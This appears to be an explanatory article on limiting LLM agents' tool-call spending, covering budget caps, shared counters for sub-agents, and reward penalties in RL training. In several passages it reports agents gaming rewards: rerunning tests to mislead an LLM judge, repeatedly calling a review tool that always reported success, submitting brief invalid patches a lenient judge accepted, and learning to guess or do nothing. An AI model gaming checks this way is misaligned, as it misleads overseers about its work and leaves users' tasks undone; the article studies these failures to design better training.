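Harnesses can also cause loops by shortening the history. With its full history, Qwen3-8B repeated a call and got the same result in 29.0% of CodeGym tasks. When the harness summarised the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens, the share rose to 57.3%. Chen, Singh and colleagues then deleted only the record of the latest call from 300 such histories, and the model's chance of immediately repeating that call rose from 3.3% to 48.8%. A detector in the harness keeps its own record, so it can still recognise a repeat when the earlier call is no longer in the model's context.

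TokenOps combines several of these responses. When an agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, it first adds a correction to the prompt and halts the run only if that fails. At about 80% of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer with the information it already has. In Microsoft's 27 trials, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that succeeded within the spending cap rose from 18 to 26. But Microsoft compared TokenOps with no controls, so the trials don't show how much the detectors and corrections add to a simple cap.

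### Why a monthly limit misses a runaway run

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 incidents of agents overspending from public reports on 21 software projects. In the most expensive, a user reported about $2,150 of unintended charges. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because of a loop in the feature that summarises long conversations. Khan searched for failures, so the collection shows that overspending recurs across projects but not how common it is.

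Many companies rely on a monthly spending limit for each team or API key (the code that identifies a customer to the provider). Microsoft points out that the total spend such a limit checks may not be known until the run has finished. Even with an up-to-date total, the limit would be far too high to stop a single runaway run early. If a team normally spends $0.50 per run and has a monthly limit of $5,000, one runaway run on the first day can cost as much as 10,000 normal runs before the limit applies. The limit then blocks the whole team for the rest of the month.

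A cap on each run solves this if the software can match each call to its run. LiteLLM can count a call towards a session only if the call carries the session's identifier, and developers can set it to reject calls without one. Its counters also expire after an hour by default, so a run that continues past then gets a new allowance.

A step cap is a poor substitute for a spending cap. Khan gave several systems a budget of $0.0054 and a task that made them retry repeatedly. Systems that counted only steps overspent by up to 1,395%, while those that added up the cost after each reply allowed one call too many. Even one extra call is a large percentage of such a small budget, but the test shows that a step cap puts no fixed limit on spending.

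Khan's own program estimates the maximum cost of each call in advance and blocks the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. It never exceeded the budget in these tests. But its default estimate sets aside four to six times the actual cost, so it may block calls that the agent could have afforded. The method is also unreliable for models whose providers charge for hidden reasoning, because the developer can't predict how much of it there will be.

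### How sub-agents escape a limit

Agents can start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of a task. According to *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, Claude Fable 5 did this in 89% of its runs and started an average of 4.9 sub-agents per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely did. If a $2 cap applies to each agent separately, a main agent and five sub-agents can spend $12 in total.

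In Microsoft's own test system, two agents were supposed to share a budget of $2. One did research and passed its findings to the other, which wrote a summary. Each ran as a separate program with its own counter, which started at zero, so together they could spend $4 without either exceeding its limit. Microsoft fixed this by having both agents record their spending in one shared place.

A shared counter can still fail if agents use it at the same moment. Suppose $1 remains and three sub-agents each try to make a call that costs $0.80. If all three check the balance before any records its spending, each finds enough money for its call, and together they spend $2.40. When Khan reproduced this conflict, an unprotected counter allowed overspending in all 30 runs. An ordinary counter with a lock, which lets only one agent check and update the balance at a time, never did.

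Another solution is to divide the money before the sub-agents start. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses this rule:

parent's own spending + total of its sub-agents' budgets ≤ parent's budget

If every agent keeps to its own budget, the rule limits the whole group to the amount given to the first agent, however many levels of delegation there are. Retries count against the same budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) applies a similar principle to other limits, including the number of levels. No limit can increase when one agent delegates to another, and the surrounding software keeps count, so an agent can't raise its own allowance.

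Dividing the budget in advance can leave one agent with unused money while another needs more. A parent agent with $10 might keep $4 and give three sub-agents $2 each. If one sub-agent finishes after spending $0.50 and another runs out halfway through its work, the first one's remaining $1.50 helps only if the harness can reassign it.

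## How are calls, repeats and no-op steps penalised in training?

A cap can end a wasteful run, but it doesn't change the model, so the next run is likely to be just as wasteful. A tight cap during training would let only short rollouts finish, but Chen and colleagues point out that this cuts off valid rollouts on problems that need several calls. A cost penalty instead lets the rollout finish and then reduces its reward.

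Penalty formulas differ mainly in how they define too many calls. The simplest penalises every call. Others compare the number of calls with an allowance, the shortest successful rollout, or a budget that the developer fixes before training.

### Step costs before language models

Step penalties predate LLM agents. In a textbook example by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, an agent crosses a small grid towards a goal and has to avoid a lava square. It receives +1 at the goal, −1 in the lava and −0.04 for every other step. Without discounting, an agent that reaches the goal after five penalised steps scores 0.80 and one that needs ten scores 0.60, so training favours the shorter route.

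A step penalty can also speed up learning. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) explains this using a 1993 analysis by Koenig and Simmons of an agent that initially estimates the value of every action as zero. If only the goal carries a reward, the estimates stay at zero until the agent reaches the goal by chance, which can take a time exponential in the number of states. If every step carries a reward of -1, the actions the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, so it explores systematically. The time needed then grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

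The size of the step penalty matters too. Sowerby and colleagues computed different rewards for the grid (−0.0223 per step, +0.6119 at the goal and −1 in the lava). The best route stayed the same, but over 100,000 steps the agent preferred the right action 88,364 times, compared with 83,666 under the textbook rewards.

The argument about exploration doesn't carry over directly to LLM agents, because a pretrained model doesn't start with an estimate of zero for every action. For these agents, the main purpose of the step penalty is to save calls. An LLM agent can also end the run at any step by giving an answer, whereas the grid agent has to keep moving until it reaches the goal or the lava. If the LLM agent's only reward were −1 per step, its best policy would be to answer immediately, right or wrong. The reward therefore has to depend on success as well as the number of steps.

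### A fixed charge for every call

The simplest version for an LLM agent is:

reward = correctness − charge × number of calls

With a penalty of 0.05 per call, a correct answer after five calls receives a reward of 0.75. Zeng and colleagues used this penalty in the mathematics experiment described earlier, but applied it only to correct answers.

*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong et al., 2026) argues that adding an efficiency penalty to the correctness reward works badly under GRPO, whatever the penalty's size. If the penalty is high, such as 0.2 per call, a correct answer after five calls gets a reward of 0, the same as a wrong answer with no calls. If it is low, it barely affects the advantage, because the gap between success and failure accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

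The point about low charges holds only for groups that contain both successes and failures. Suppose the charge is 0.01 and a group has four rollouts, two with 2 calls and two with 5. If one rollout of each length succeeds, the short success has an advantage of +1.03 and the long one +0.97, so the three extra calls hardly matter. If all four succeed, GRPO magnifies the small difference, as described earlier, and the short ones have +1 and the long ones −1. The same happens when all four fail, which means that training then favours the rollouts that failed with fewer calls. (The next section covers where this can lead.)

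Yan and colleagues avoid both problems by keeping two scores. One is for accuracy, and GRPO compares it across the whole group as usual. The other is for efficiency:

efficiency reward = 1 ÷ (number of calls + 1) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

A correct answer scores 1 with no calls, 0.5 with one and 0.17 with five. The training program compares this score only among correct rollouts, and ignores it if there are fewer than two. Including wrong answers, which score 0, would lower the average and make even a correct rollout with wasteful calls look efficient. The program then adds the two resulting updates, each with its own weight. Yan and colleagues used this method to train Metis, a model that answers questions about images. Its rate of tool use fell from 98% to 2% while its accuracy rose. Most of those questions evidently didn't need a tool, which favours a formula that gives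 the highest score to correct answers that use no calls.

### A charge only above an allowance

Some tasks need many calls, and an agent may have to look around before it knows which ones. Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesize and Reward*, therefore let the agent make a certain number of calls free of charge. They trained models on 20 working services, such as a bank, an email account and a file system, with 343 tools in total. Each task came with a reference solution, and half a point of the reward was for coverage, the share of the reference steps that the agent's calls matched. Coverage encourages extra calls, because another call may add a match and can't take one away. The penalty is meant to counter this:

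allowance = calls in the reference solution + half as many again, rounded up

penalty = 0.5 × (calls − allowance) ÷ allowance, if the agent exceeds the allowance

A task with four reference calls has an allowance of six. An agent that makes eight gets a penalty of 0.17, which is weighted by 0.15 and so lowers the total by 0.025. There is no penalty for making too few calls, since that already lowers the agent's coverage.

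The efficiency penalty is small compared with the other rewards. In this example, each call above the allowance lowers the reward by 0.0125, while matching one more of the four reference steps raises it by 0.125. Considering only these two parts, an extra call is worth making if it has better than a one-in-ten chance of finding a missing step. Another part of the reward, worth up to 0.2, discourages some of these guesses more strongly because it depends on the share of the agent's calls that use a tool from the reference solution. If four of the eight calls went to unrelated tools, the agent would lose 0.1 from this part, four times as much as the efficiency penalty. If those four calls repeated the right tools instead, it would lose nothing from this part, and the efficiency penalty would be the main thing discouraging them.

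Abdelaziz and colleagues retrained Qwen3-4B without the penalty, and again with the penalty but no free calls beyond the reference number. They tested the results on three benchmarks of tool use:

| Reward in training | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty with no extra allowance | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

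On the first two benchmarks, the strict penalty gave worse results than no penalty. This fits the idea that agents need room for exploratory calls, but the 6.6-point gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because changing only the model that wrote the training conversations, with the same reward, lowered Qwen3-4B's BFCL score by 6.4 points. The strict penalty also did slightly better than the full reward on T-Eval.

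*Failure makes the agent stronger* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) also penalises agents for making too few calls. Before weighting, the penalty is the difference between the agent's number of calls and the reference number, divided by the larger of the two. If the reference has three calls, the penalty is 0.4 for an agent that makes five and 0.67 for an agent that makes one, so two missing calls are penalised more than two extra ones.

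### The shortest success as the standard

An allowance requires a reference solution, which many training tasks don't have. In *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) assume that each combination of question and model has a minimum number of calls that leads to a correct answer. Their method, Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization (OTC-PO), estimates this minimum from the model's own rollouts.

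One method multiplies the reward for correctness by a coefficient that shrinks as the number of calls grows. A wrong answer earns zero whatever the coefficient, so an agent can't make up for it by saving calls. Among correct answers, the one with the fewest calls should earn the most.

The GRPO version estimates the minimum number of calls as the lowest number used in any correct rollout in a group. If the model later solves the same question with fewer calls, the estimate falls. Correct rollouts that use more calls get a smaller coefficient.

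The version for PPO can't compare rollouts in this way, because it doesn't sample several for the same question in one update. It uses a formula based only on the number of calls, *m*:

coefficient = cos(*m*π ÷ (2*m* + *c*))

The coefficient is 1 with no calls and approaches 0 as the number of calls grows. It falls more slowly when the constant *c* is larger. If *c* is 4, the coefficient is 0.87 for one call, 0.71 for two and 0.43 for five. Wang, Qian and colleagues considered tracking the minimum here too, but found that it made training take much longer.

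Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, apply a similar idea to search agents. They record the fewest searches that have led to a correct answer to each question so far, and calculate an efficiency score from the number above that minimum:

efficiency score = e^(−0.75 × extra searches) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

The score is 1 with no extra searches, 0.47 with one and 0.22 with two. It makes up half of the reward, and the other half measures how closely the answer's wording matches the reference answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 1.62 searches with this reward and its answers scored 54.1. When Lan and colleagues removed the efficiency adjustment, it averaged 2.06 searches and its answers scored 54.5. The adjustment reduced searches by about a fifth with little change in answer quality.

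Ye and colleagues object that a standard based on the model's own rollouts moves as the model changes. As rollouts get shorter, so does the shortest successful one, which sets a stricter standard for the others. The standard also tightens if one rollout in eight guesses the right answer without searching, because the minimum drops to zero searches and the seven that looked up the answer all appear wasteful. In Lan and colleagues' version, the recorded minimum for a question can only fall, so one lucky guess would affect that question for the rest of training.

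*AdaTIR* (2026) adapts its penalty to the difficulty of the problem and reports better results than OTC-PO on competition mathematics with a small model. But the model trained with it could make only one tool call per problem, so the result may not apply to longer runs.

### A reference budget fixed before training

Ye and colleagues designed CARE-PO to use a fixed reference budget for each task, which another language model sets before training begins by estimating how many calls the task needs.

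The estimating model starts from a recorded run that solved the task. It reduces the run to its essential steps, proposes the number of steps as the budget, and lists the evidence that the steps have to find. A second prompt is then used to check the budget on the assumption that it is too low, and the budget is re-estimated if the steps aren't coherent. The 300 tasks that Ye and colleagues used for training had recorded runs of 7 to 12 calls and reference budgets of 3 to 5.

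A somewhat wrong budget does limited damage. If two runs have the same outcome and evidence, the one with fewer charged calls always scores higher, and the budget affects only the size of the difference.

The reward has two parts:

reward = value × efficiency

The value is 1 if the agent completes the task. If it fails, the value is the share of the required evidence that it found, multiplied by a factor of less than one third. The efficiency part depends on the agent's cost, *u*:

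efficiency = 1 + λ × tanh(γ × (1 − *u*))

*u* = (calls + repeated calls) ÷ reference budget + share of required evidence not found

The cost is measured in budgets, so an agent with a cost of 2 has used twice its budget. The formula counts each repeat once among the calls and once separately, so a repeat adds as much as two ordinary calls. Missing evidence also raises the cost. Finding only half of the evidence adds half a budget to the cost, even if the answer is correct.

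The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Ye and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which keeps the efficiency multiplier between 0.5 and 1.5. A run that uses exactly its budget has a multiplier of 1. The curve is steepest at that point, so an extra call changes the multiplier most when the agent has just used up its budget, while going from 15 to 16 calls hardly changes it. The bounds also ensure that every success earns more than every failure, because a success earns at least 0.5 and a failure earns less than a third of 1.5, which is 0.5. A fixed penalty per call can't guarantee this, because the total penalty on a long successful run may exceed the reward for a correct answer.

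The setting γ controls how steep the curve is. It is 1 by default, but during training some prompts are tagged for low effort and others for high effort. Each call incurs a larger penalty under the low-effort tag and a smaller one under the high-effort tag. The model learns both behaviours, so a user can choose between them without retraining it.

Suppose a task has a reference budget of 3, and the agent finds all the evidence and answers correctly after 5 calls, one of which is an exact repeat. The repeat counts twice, so the total is 6 calls, and 6 ÷ 3 gives a cost of 2. With γ at 1, the multiplier is 1 + 0.5 × tanh(−1), or about 0.62.

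The evidence term is meant to stop the agent from skipping research to save calls. If a task has a budget of three calls and three pieces of evidence to find, skipping one piece lowers the call penalty by 1/3 but raises the missing-evidence penalty by 1/3, so the agent gains nothing. Ye and colleagues chose only tasks where the budget was at least as large as the number of pieces, so the agent never gains by skipping evidence.

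The term reduces the incentive to guess but doesn't remove it. A correct answer with no calls counts as using one full budget and gets a multiplier of 1, the same as a run that found everything in three calls. It still scores higher than a correct, fully researched answer that took four calls, which gets a multiplier of 0.84.

When Ye and colleagues removed the evidence term from the cost for Qwen3.5-9B, the success rate on GAIA fell only from 39.8% to 39.6%, but the average number of calls rose from 3.42 to 4.00. All of the increase came from runs with wrong answers. So at this model size, the term shortened failed runs but had little effect on accuracy.

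### One run under each formula

The table applies the formulas to three correct runs on the same task. The reference solution and the shortest successful run so far each have three calls. All three runs in the table find the full evidence, and each would receive a reward of 1 without a penalty.

| Formula | 3 calls | 5 different calls | 5 calls, one a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed charge of 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
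| Yan and colleagues, efficiency reward only | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Abdelaziz and colleagues | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OTC-PO for PPO, with *c* = 4 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Lan and colleagues | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| CARE-PO | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The allowance for this task is five calls, so Abdelaziz and colleagues' penalty doesn't apply to any of the runs. Only CARE-PO distinguishes the run with a repeat from the run with five different calls.

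A lower number in the table doesn't necessarily mean more pressure on the model, since GRPO compares rewards only within a group. If these three runs formed a group, the fixed charge would give them advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and CARE-PO would give +1.38, −0.41 and −0.96. The short run gets about the same advantage under both, but only CARE-PO penalises five useful calls less than four useful calls and a repeat.

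### Why a plain count isn't enough

If a penalty only counts calls, dropping a repeated search reduces it by the same amount as dropping a new one, even though the new search might find something. A larger penalty for repeats makes them the better calls to drop.

With the low-effort tag, Qwen3.5-9B made fewer calls after training. Ye and colleagues had a judge model label the calls it dropped. The judge classed 58% as repeats, 20% as adding nothing new and 21% as necessary, so most of the dropped calls were unneeded. The result doesn't show how much the double penalty contributed, because Ye and colleagues didn't train a version without it.

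CARE-PO counts a call as a repeat if an earlier call in the run had the same tool name and the same arguments, after the program has removed trivial differences in format. This is stricter than the test the researchers used to study wasted calls, which accepted arguments that were 80% similar if the results were at least 90% similar. Exact matching rarely flags a useful call by mistake, which matters because each such mistake trains the model against a useful call. However, a reworded search escapes the extra penalty for repeats, so an agent could learn to change a word instead of dropping the search, though it would still receive the penalty for one call.

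Counting tool calls misses some no-op steps because they involve no tool call. If the model writes "I will now look at the tests" and does nothing else, the count stays the same, but the developer still pays for a model call that reads the whole history. Other no-op steps make a tool call, such as a command that waits five seconds or prints a fixed sentence, which counts the same as an edit that fixes the bug. To catch these steps, the training program has to check what each command does.

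The penalty may also discourage the wrong steps. If one reward covers the whole rollout, penalising one repeat also makes the useful steps around it less likely. Unless the penalty applies to the repeat alone, the model can learn which step caused it only by comparing many rollouts.

### Penalties on individual steps

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, penalise individual steps, originally to stop agents from exploiting another reward. They trained agents on programming and command-line tasks. The agent first explores the task and writes a plan with stages, such as reproducing a bug, fixing it and checking the fix. Another model translates the plan into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and states what must be true at the end of each stage. After the run, the training program assigns each step to a stage and gives the agent a stage reward of +1 if it met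 the stage's goal and −1 if it didn't.

Code can check some of these goals directly, but others need a language model as a judge, and an agent can mislead the judge. For example, if a stage requires repeated attempts to fix and retest the code, the agent can run the same test command several times without fixing anything, which makes the record look like persistent work.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues therefore added a step penalty, which is −1 for a step that breaks a rule and 0 for any other. No step can earn credit from it, so an agent can't collect points by performing steps that look good to the rules. Programs written in Lean and Python apply six rules, without a language model:

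| Behaviour | What the rule penalises |
|---|---|
| Consecutive repetition | The third run in a row of the same command |
| No-operation commands | Commands that only exit, wait or return "true" |
| Constant output | Shell commands that only print fixed text |
| Print-only scripts | Code, in Python for example, that does nothing except print fixed values |
| No action | A step before the final one with no command or tool call |
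| Rerun without progress | The same command again within a stage, with no call that changes the environment |

The program combines the rewards in three steps. The outcome is +1 if the agent solves the task and −1 if it fails.

1. Base score = outcome + 0.5 × stage reward if the agent solved the task, or outcome + 0.2 × stage reward if it failed.
2. If a step breaks a rule, its score is −1 or the base score, whichever is lower. Otherwise it keeps the base score.
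3. If none of the rollouts in the group succeeded, or at least 75% did, training uses the score from step 2. In all other groups, it uses only the outcome.

The first two steps produce these scores:

| Result | Ordinary step | Step that breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Task solved, stage goal met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Task solved, stage goal missed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Task failed, stage goal met | −0.8 | −1 |
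| Task failed, stage goal missed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

In a successful run, a useless step therefore scores as badly as failing the task. The training program then compares each step's score with the scores of other steps in the same stage, across all rollouts in the group. It compares a rerun of the tests with other checking steps, so the penalty makes the rerun less likely without making the bug fix less likely.

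The penalty has gaps. If the agent fails both the stage and the task, a useless step scores no worse than any other. If reruns mislead the judge, only the reruns lose their undeserved reward, and the other steps in the stage keep theirs. The third step of the calculation also switches the penalty off in many groups. With 32 rollouts per group, as in the main training runs, the penalty applies only if none or at least 24 succeed. The researchers chose these groups because outcome rewards alone give a less stable training signal there, and because using stage rewards in fewer groups gives the agent fewer chances to exploit them.

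Qwen3.5-9B solved 56.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified after 30 training steps with the penalty, and 49.4% after 30 steps without it. The version trained without the penalty made 18.7% more tool calls. It also repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model did, while the version trained with the penalty hardly ever repeated them. Without the penalty, the model learned to print fixed text and rerun commands that only read files, which filled its context and contributed little to the solution.

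This is good evidence that the stage rewards needed a safeguard. It is weaker evidence about step penalties in general, because an agent trained only on outcomes has no judge to mislead and less reason to add unnecessary steps. The experiment also removed all six rules at once, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Repeats that an agent should make

Repeating a call is sometimes the right action. For example, an agent may need to reload a web page that failed because the server was busy, or rerun a test after an edit.

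The rules in *Lean4AgenticRL* let an agent rerun its tests without a penalty after an edit, because the edit changes the environment. But the listed rules have no exception for a command that timed out. If nothing had changed since the first attempt, a second attempt would come under the rule on reruns without progress, even though the rule on consecutive repetition allows two attempts.

CARE-PO has a similar problem, because it compares only the tool and its arguments and doesn't check whether the first call worked. Suppose a task has a budget of 3 and the agent makes the three calls it needs, but one times out and the agent has to retry it. The agent has made four calls, but the retry counts twice, so the total is five and the multiplier is 0.71. The multiplier would be 0.84 if the retry counted once, and 1 if the failed call weren't counted at all.

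The agent should still retry if it needs the result, because a correct answer with a multiplier of 0.71 scores higher than any failure, which scores below 0.5. The penalty is more likely to discourage a retry when the agent could guess the answer without the missing page. If the task has three pieces of evidence and the agent guesses correctly after finding two, the penalty counts three calls, including the one that timed out, plus a third of a budget for the missing piece. The multiplier is then 0.84, compared with 0.71 if the agent retries, so guessing scores higher than checking.

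One solution is to compare the results as well as the calls. If the first attempt returned an error and the second returned the page, the second wasn't redundant, and the program could penalise it as a call but not also as a repeat. Two timeouts in a row would still look like a repeat, so the program would also need to recognise temporary errors. Alternatively, the harness can retry failed calls itself and show the model only the final result, so the model never has to repeat them.

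Repeating an identical call helps with only some failures. If the agent misspelled a file name, the same call will fail again, so it is appropriate to penalise the repeat. Su and colleagues train models for this case on about 5,000 examples in which a call fails, the model explains why, and it then makes a corrected call. Their reward compares the agent's calls with those in a reference solution, which may contain the same call more than once, so a repeat that appears in the reference counts as correct. This works only for tasks where someone has already worked out which calls the agent should make.

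## How can a cost penalty backfire?

Developers add a cost penalty to eliminate wasted calls, but it also makes useful calls less rewarding. An agent can raise its score by working more efficiently or by doing less of the task. On hard tasks, doing less is often easier to learn, and in the worst case the agent stops making calls altogether.

### When giving up scores higher than trying

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, each call costs 0.02, and a task takes 20 calls with a 30% chance of success. The expected reward is 0.3 − 20 × 0.02 = −0.1. An agent that quits at once gets 0, so quitting is the better policy. Trying pays only if:

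chance of success × reward for success > charge × number of calls

A 20-call task is therefore worth attempting only if the agent's success rate is above 40%, while the threshold for a four-call task is only 8%. If the agent can guess the right answer 5% of the time without any calls, guessing is worth 0.05, and the 20-call attempt has to succeed more than 45% of the time to beat guessing. The penalty most discourages attempts at long, uncertain tasks, where an agent is most likely to need its tools.

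At a 30% success rate, each success takes 67 calls on average, so the agent would be right to quit if a success were worth only 50 calls to the developer. But a developer who chooses a penalty of 0.02 per call just to reduce useless calls may not notice that it also sets the value of a success at 50 calls.

### How GRPO magnifies a small charge

GRPO compares rollouts within one group, so even a tiny penalty can determine the update. Suppose three rollouts all fail, after 4, 8 and 12 calls, and the penalty is 0.01 per call. Their rewards are −0.04, −0.08 and −0.12, with a standard deviation of 0.033, so their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The model learns only to fail with fewer calls, whereas without the penalty all three rollouts would score 0 and it would learn nothing from them.

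A smaller penalty doesn't help. At 0.0001 per call, the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation both shrink to a hundredth, so the advantages stay almost exactly the same.

If the 12-call rollout had solved the task, its advantage would be +1.41 and the two failures would get −0.66 and −0.75, so the danger depends on how often whole groups fail. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with only an outcome reward on tasks that required a chain of file operations. In 65% of the training iterations, the model learned nothing because every rollout in the group had failed. A per-call penalty would have pushed the model towards fewer calls in those iterations.

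The same magnification occurs when every rollout succeeds. *AdaTIR* tested this with a small mathematics model that could make one tool call per problem. When the penalty was part of the ordinary reward, training broke down near step 1,100 as the updates became extremely large. On the AIME 2025 competition, average calls per problem fell from 0.97 to 0.27, and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. The drop in accuracy is only two problems out of 30, so the breakdown in training is better evidence of harm.

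### A model that stopped using its tools

Ye and colleagues saw a model almost stop making tool calls when they tested their own implementation of OTC-PO, which takes the shortest successful rollout as its standard. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes for 500 steps. After step 300, the 27B model's average fell to 0.01 calls per rollout. In a 1,000-step run, it also ended up making no calls, and its success rate on the training tasks fell. Call counts did not collapse in the 4B and 9B models.

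Lucky guesses are a likely explanation for this. The model gains nothing by giving up early, because OTC-PO gives a failed rollout a reward of 0 however many calls it makes. But if one rollout answers correctly without a call, it scores highest in its group, and training makes guessing more common. Once every rollout guesses, the questions that need research produce groups in which every reward is 0, and these groups provide no training signal for GRPO. The model also no longer produces tool-using rollouts, which could have earned a reward on those questions.

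The experiment doesn't prove that size causes collapse. Ye and colleagues trained the 27B model with a higher learning rate than the smaller ones (0.00001 instead of 0.000006), and the method they were testing competes with their own, CARE-PO. CARE-PO used the same learning rate at 27B and settled at about three calls per rollout, so the learning rate alone wasn't enough to cause a collapse. But they didn't report a 27B run with only an outcome reward, and tool-using models can collapse without any cost penalty. *AdaTIR* notes that models trained with Search-R1, a method for search agents, tend to collapse after about 200 steps.

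A penalty can also reduce accuracy without causing a collapse. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the untrained 4B model made 3.09 calls per question and answered 66.0% correctly. After OTC-PO training, it made 1.51 calls per question and answered 52.0% correctly.

A very low call count isn't always a failure, though. On GSM8K's school-level problems, *AdaTIR* reduced a 7B model's average call count from 0.83 to 0.02 while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. Developers therefore have to track both success rate and call count, preferably on tasks that the model can't solve without tools.

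### The inaction trap

Li and Shi use the term "inaction trap" for training that teaches an agent to avoid penalties by doing nothing. They demonstrated it by training Qwen3-30B-A3B to prove theorems in the language Lean, with three runs for each of five reward signals. One signal penalised every proof step that caused an error and gave no reward for finishing the proof. Success fell to essentially zero in all three runs with that signal, because the model could avoid the penalty by attempting nothing.

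This result was almost inevitable because doing nothing earned the highest possible reward, 0. The experiment confirms that training finds this policy, but few developers would deliberately use a penalty alone. A more realistic signal combined the penalty with a credit for progress. Training with this signal still collapsed in two of three runs, while the third reached a 100% success rate. With the three signals that had no penalty, training did not collapse in any run.

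Penalties don't always make agents passive. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Li and Shi combined the outcome reward with a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Compared with training on the outcome reward alone, this cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per run and raised productive actions from about 4 to about 13. The 4B model solved about a tenth of the tasks with either reward, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty would hold back a more capable agent.

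They recommend four design rules:

1. Penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, and never a lack of progress.
2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the right action. For example, an agent might lose points for editing code without testing it and gain points for running the tests.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the right action during training, if necessary by showing it examples, and that it can't fake that action.

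The evidence for these rules varies. Removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. For the fourth rule, Li and Shi had a language model judge violations instead of a fixed program. The model caught every violation but raised some false alarms, and none of the three runs learned to solve the task. With the fixed program, the average success rate was 33%, but the spread of 47 points suggests that only one of the three runs succeeded.

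### Are penalties for no-op steps safe?

The first rule exists because an agent can avoid every unproductive step by taking no steps. But doing nothing avoids any penalty on actions, including one for deleting a database, so this argument alone doesn't rule out penalties for no-op steps. The practical difference between penalties is whether an agent can do the task well and still avoid them.

Suppose a bug is in one of ten files and the agent reads them in random order until it finds the bug. On average, it reads 4.5 irrelevant files first. A penalty of 0.1 for each unproductive step would deduct 0.45 points, even though the agent couldn't have known which file to open. A penalty for no-op steps would deduct nothing, because every file the agent reads is new. A no-op penalty therefore fits the first rule if no-ops are defined narrowly, but breaks it if they include every step without visible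 progress.

The rules in Wang, Friedland and colleagues' *Lean4AgenticRL* are narrow in this sense, and they improved results in the experiment described earlier. Their formula gives an agent that quits the lowest possible score, −1.2, because the agent fails both the stage and the task.

Even narrow rules can penalise useful steps. An agent may have to wait 30 seconds for a server to start, but a penalty on no-ops would apply to a command that only waits. The agent could avoid the penalty by combining the wait with its next command. This does no harm, but it shows how easily an agent can get around a rule about the form of a command.

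Li and Shi tested a similar penalty on real software bugs, penalising an 8B agent for rerunning a failed command. The penalised behaviour declined without the agent becoming passive, and its productive actions rose from about 1.5 per run to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another. But credits for testing and editing caused part of the increase, and the agent solved essentially no bugs with or without the penalties.

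In *Learning to Present* (2026), an agent learned to exploit steps that changed nothing and carried no penalty. The agent made slide presentations and received a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step. One tool, which only reviewed the current slides, always reported success. The agent eventually called this tool over and over instead of making slides, while its average reward per step rose from −0.93 around step 100 to about −0.1 after step 500. The paper recommends a penalty, or a shrinking reward, for tools that report on the work without changing it. A shrinking reward is probably safer, since an agent needs to review its slides at least once.

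A specific, checkable rule can still cause inaction if it has little to do with success. On an airline customer service benchmark, Li and Shi trained an agent with general rules such as confirming before making risky calls. The agent soon stopped making those calls, so it never broke the rule but couldn't help customers either. Rules based on the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, didn't have this effect, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

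### Charging only successful runs

The most direct remedy for giving up is to deduct the charge only from correct answers. The table shows the expected reward for the 20-call task at 0.02 per call:

| Chance of success | Charge on every run | Charge on successful runs only |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.30 | 0.06 |
| 30% | −0.10 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.54 |

If the penalty applies only to successful runs, trying always has a higher average reward than quitting, as long as the total penalty is less than the reward for success. But guessing can still have a higher average reward than research. An agent that guesses correctly 20% of the time without making any calls gets an average reward of 0.20, which is more than it gets after the penalty from research that succeeds 30% of the time. OTC-PO also gives failed runs the same score regardless of how many calls they made, and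 it still collapsed.

If the penalty applies only to successful runs, wasted calls don't lower the score of a failed run. Ye and colleagues found that 15.6% of the untrained 9B model's runs on GAIA reached the 20-call cap, and almost all of these ended in a wrong answer. Runs that reached the cap accounted for 3.11 of the average 8.26 calls per question. CARE-PO, which also penalizes failed runs that waste calls, cut the 3.11 to 0.28 with the low-effort tag, and this was more than half of its total reduction in calls. Penalizing only successful runs can still reduce calls somewhat in failed ones, since OTC-PO, which does this, lowered the 9B model's average to 5.01 calls.

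The remedy also relies on an accurate check of success. *SWE-World* (2026) trained coding agents with a language model that judged their patches in place of real tests. When the judge gave verdicts without reasoning first, it accepted too many bad patches. After training step 20, the agents' runs became much shorter as they learned to submit brief, invalid solutions. A cost penalty on successful runs would probably make this worse, because the short, invalid solutions that the judge accepted would also score best on efficiency.

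Chen and colleagues reduce the penalty on difficult questions instead. Their formula multiplies the reward by:

share of failed rollouts + share of correct rollouts × efficiency

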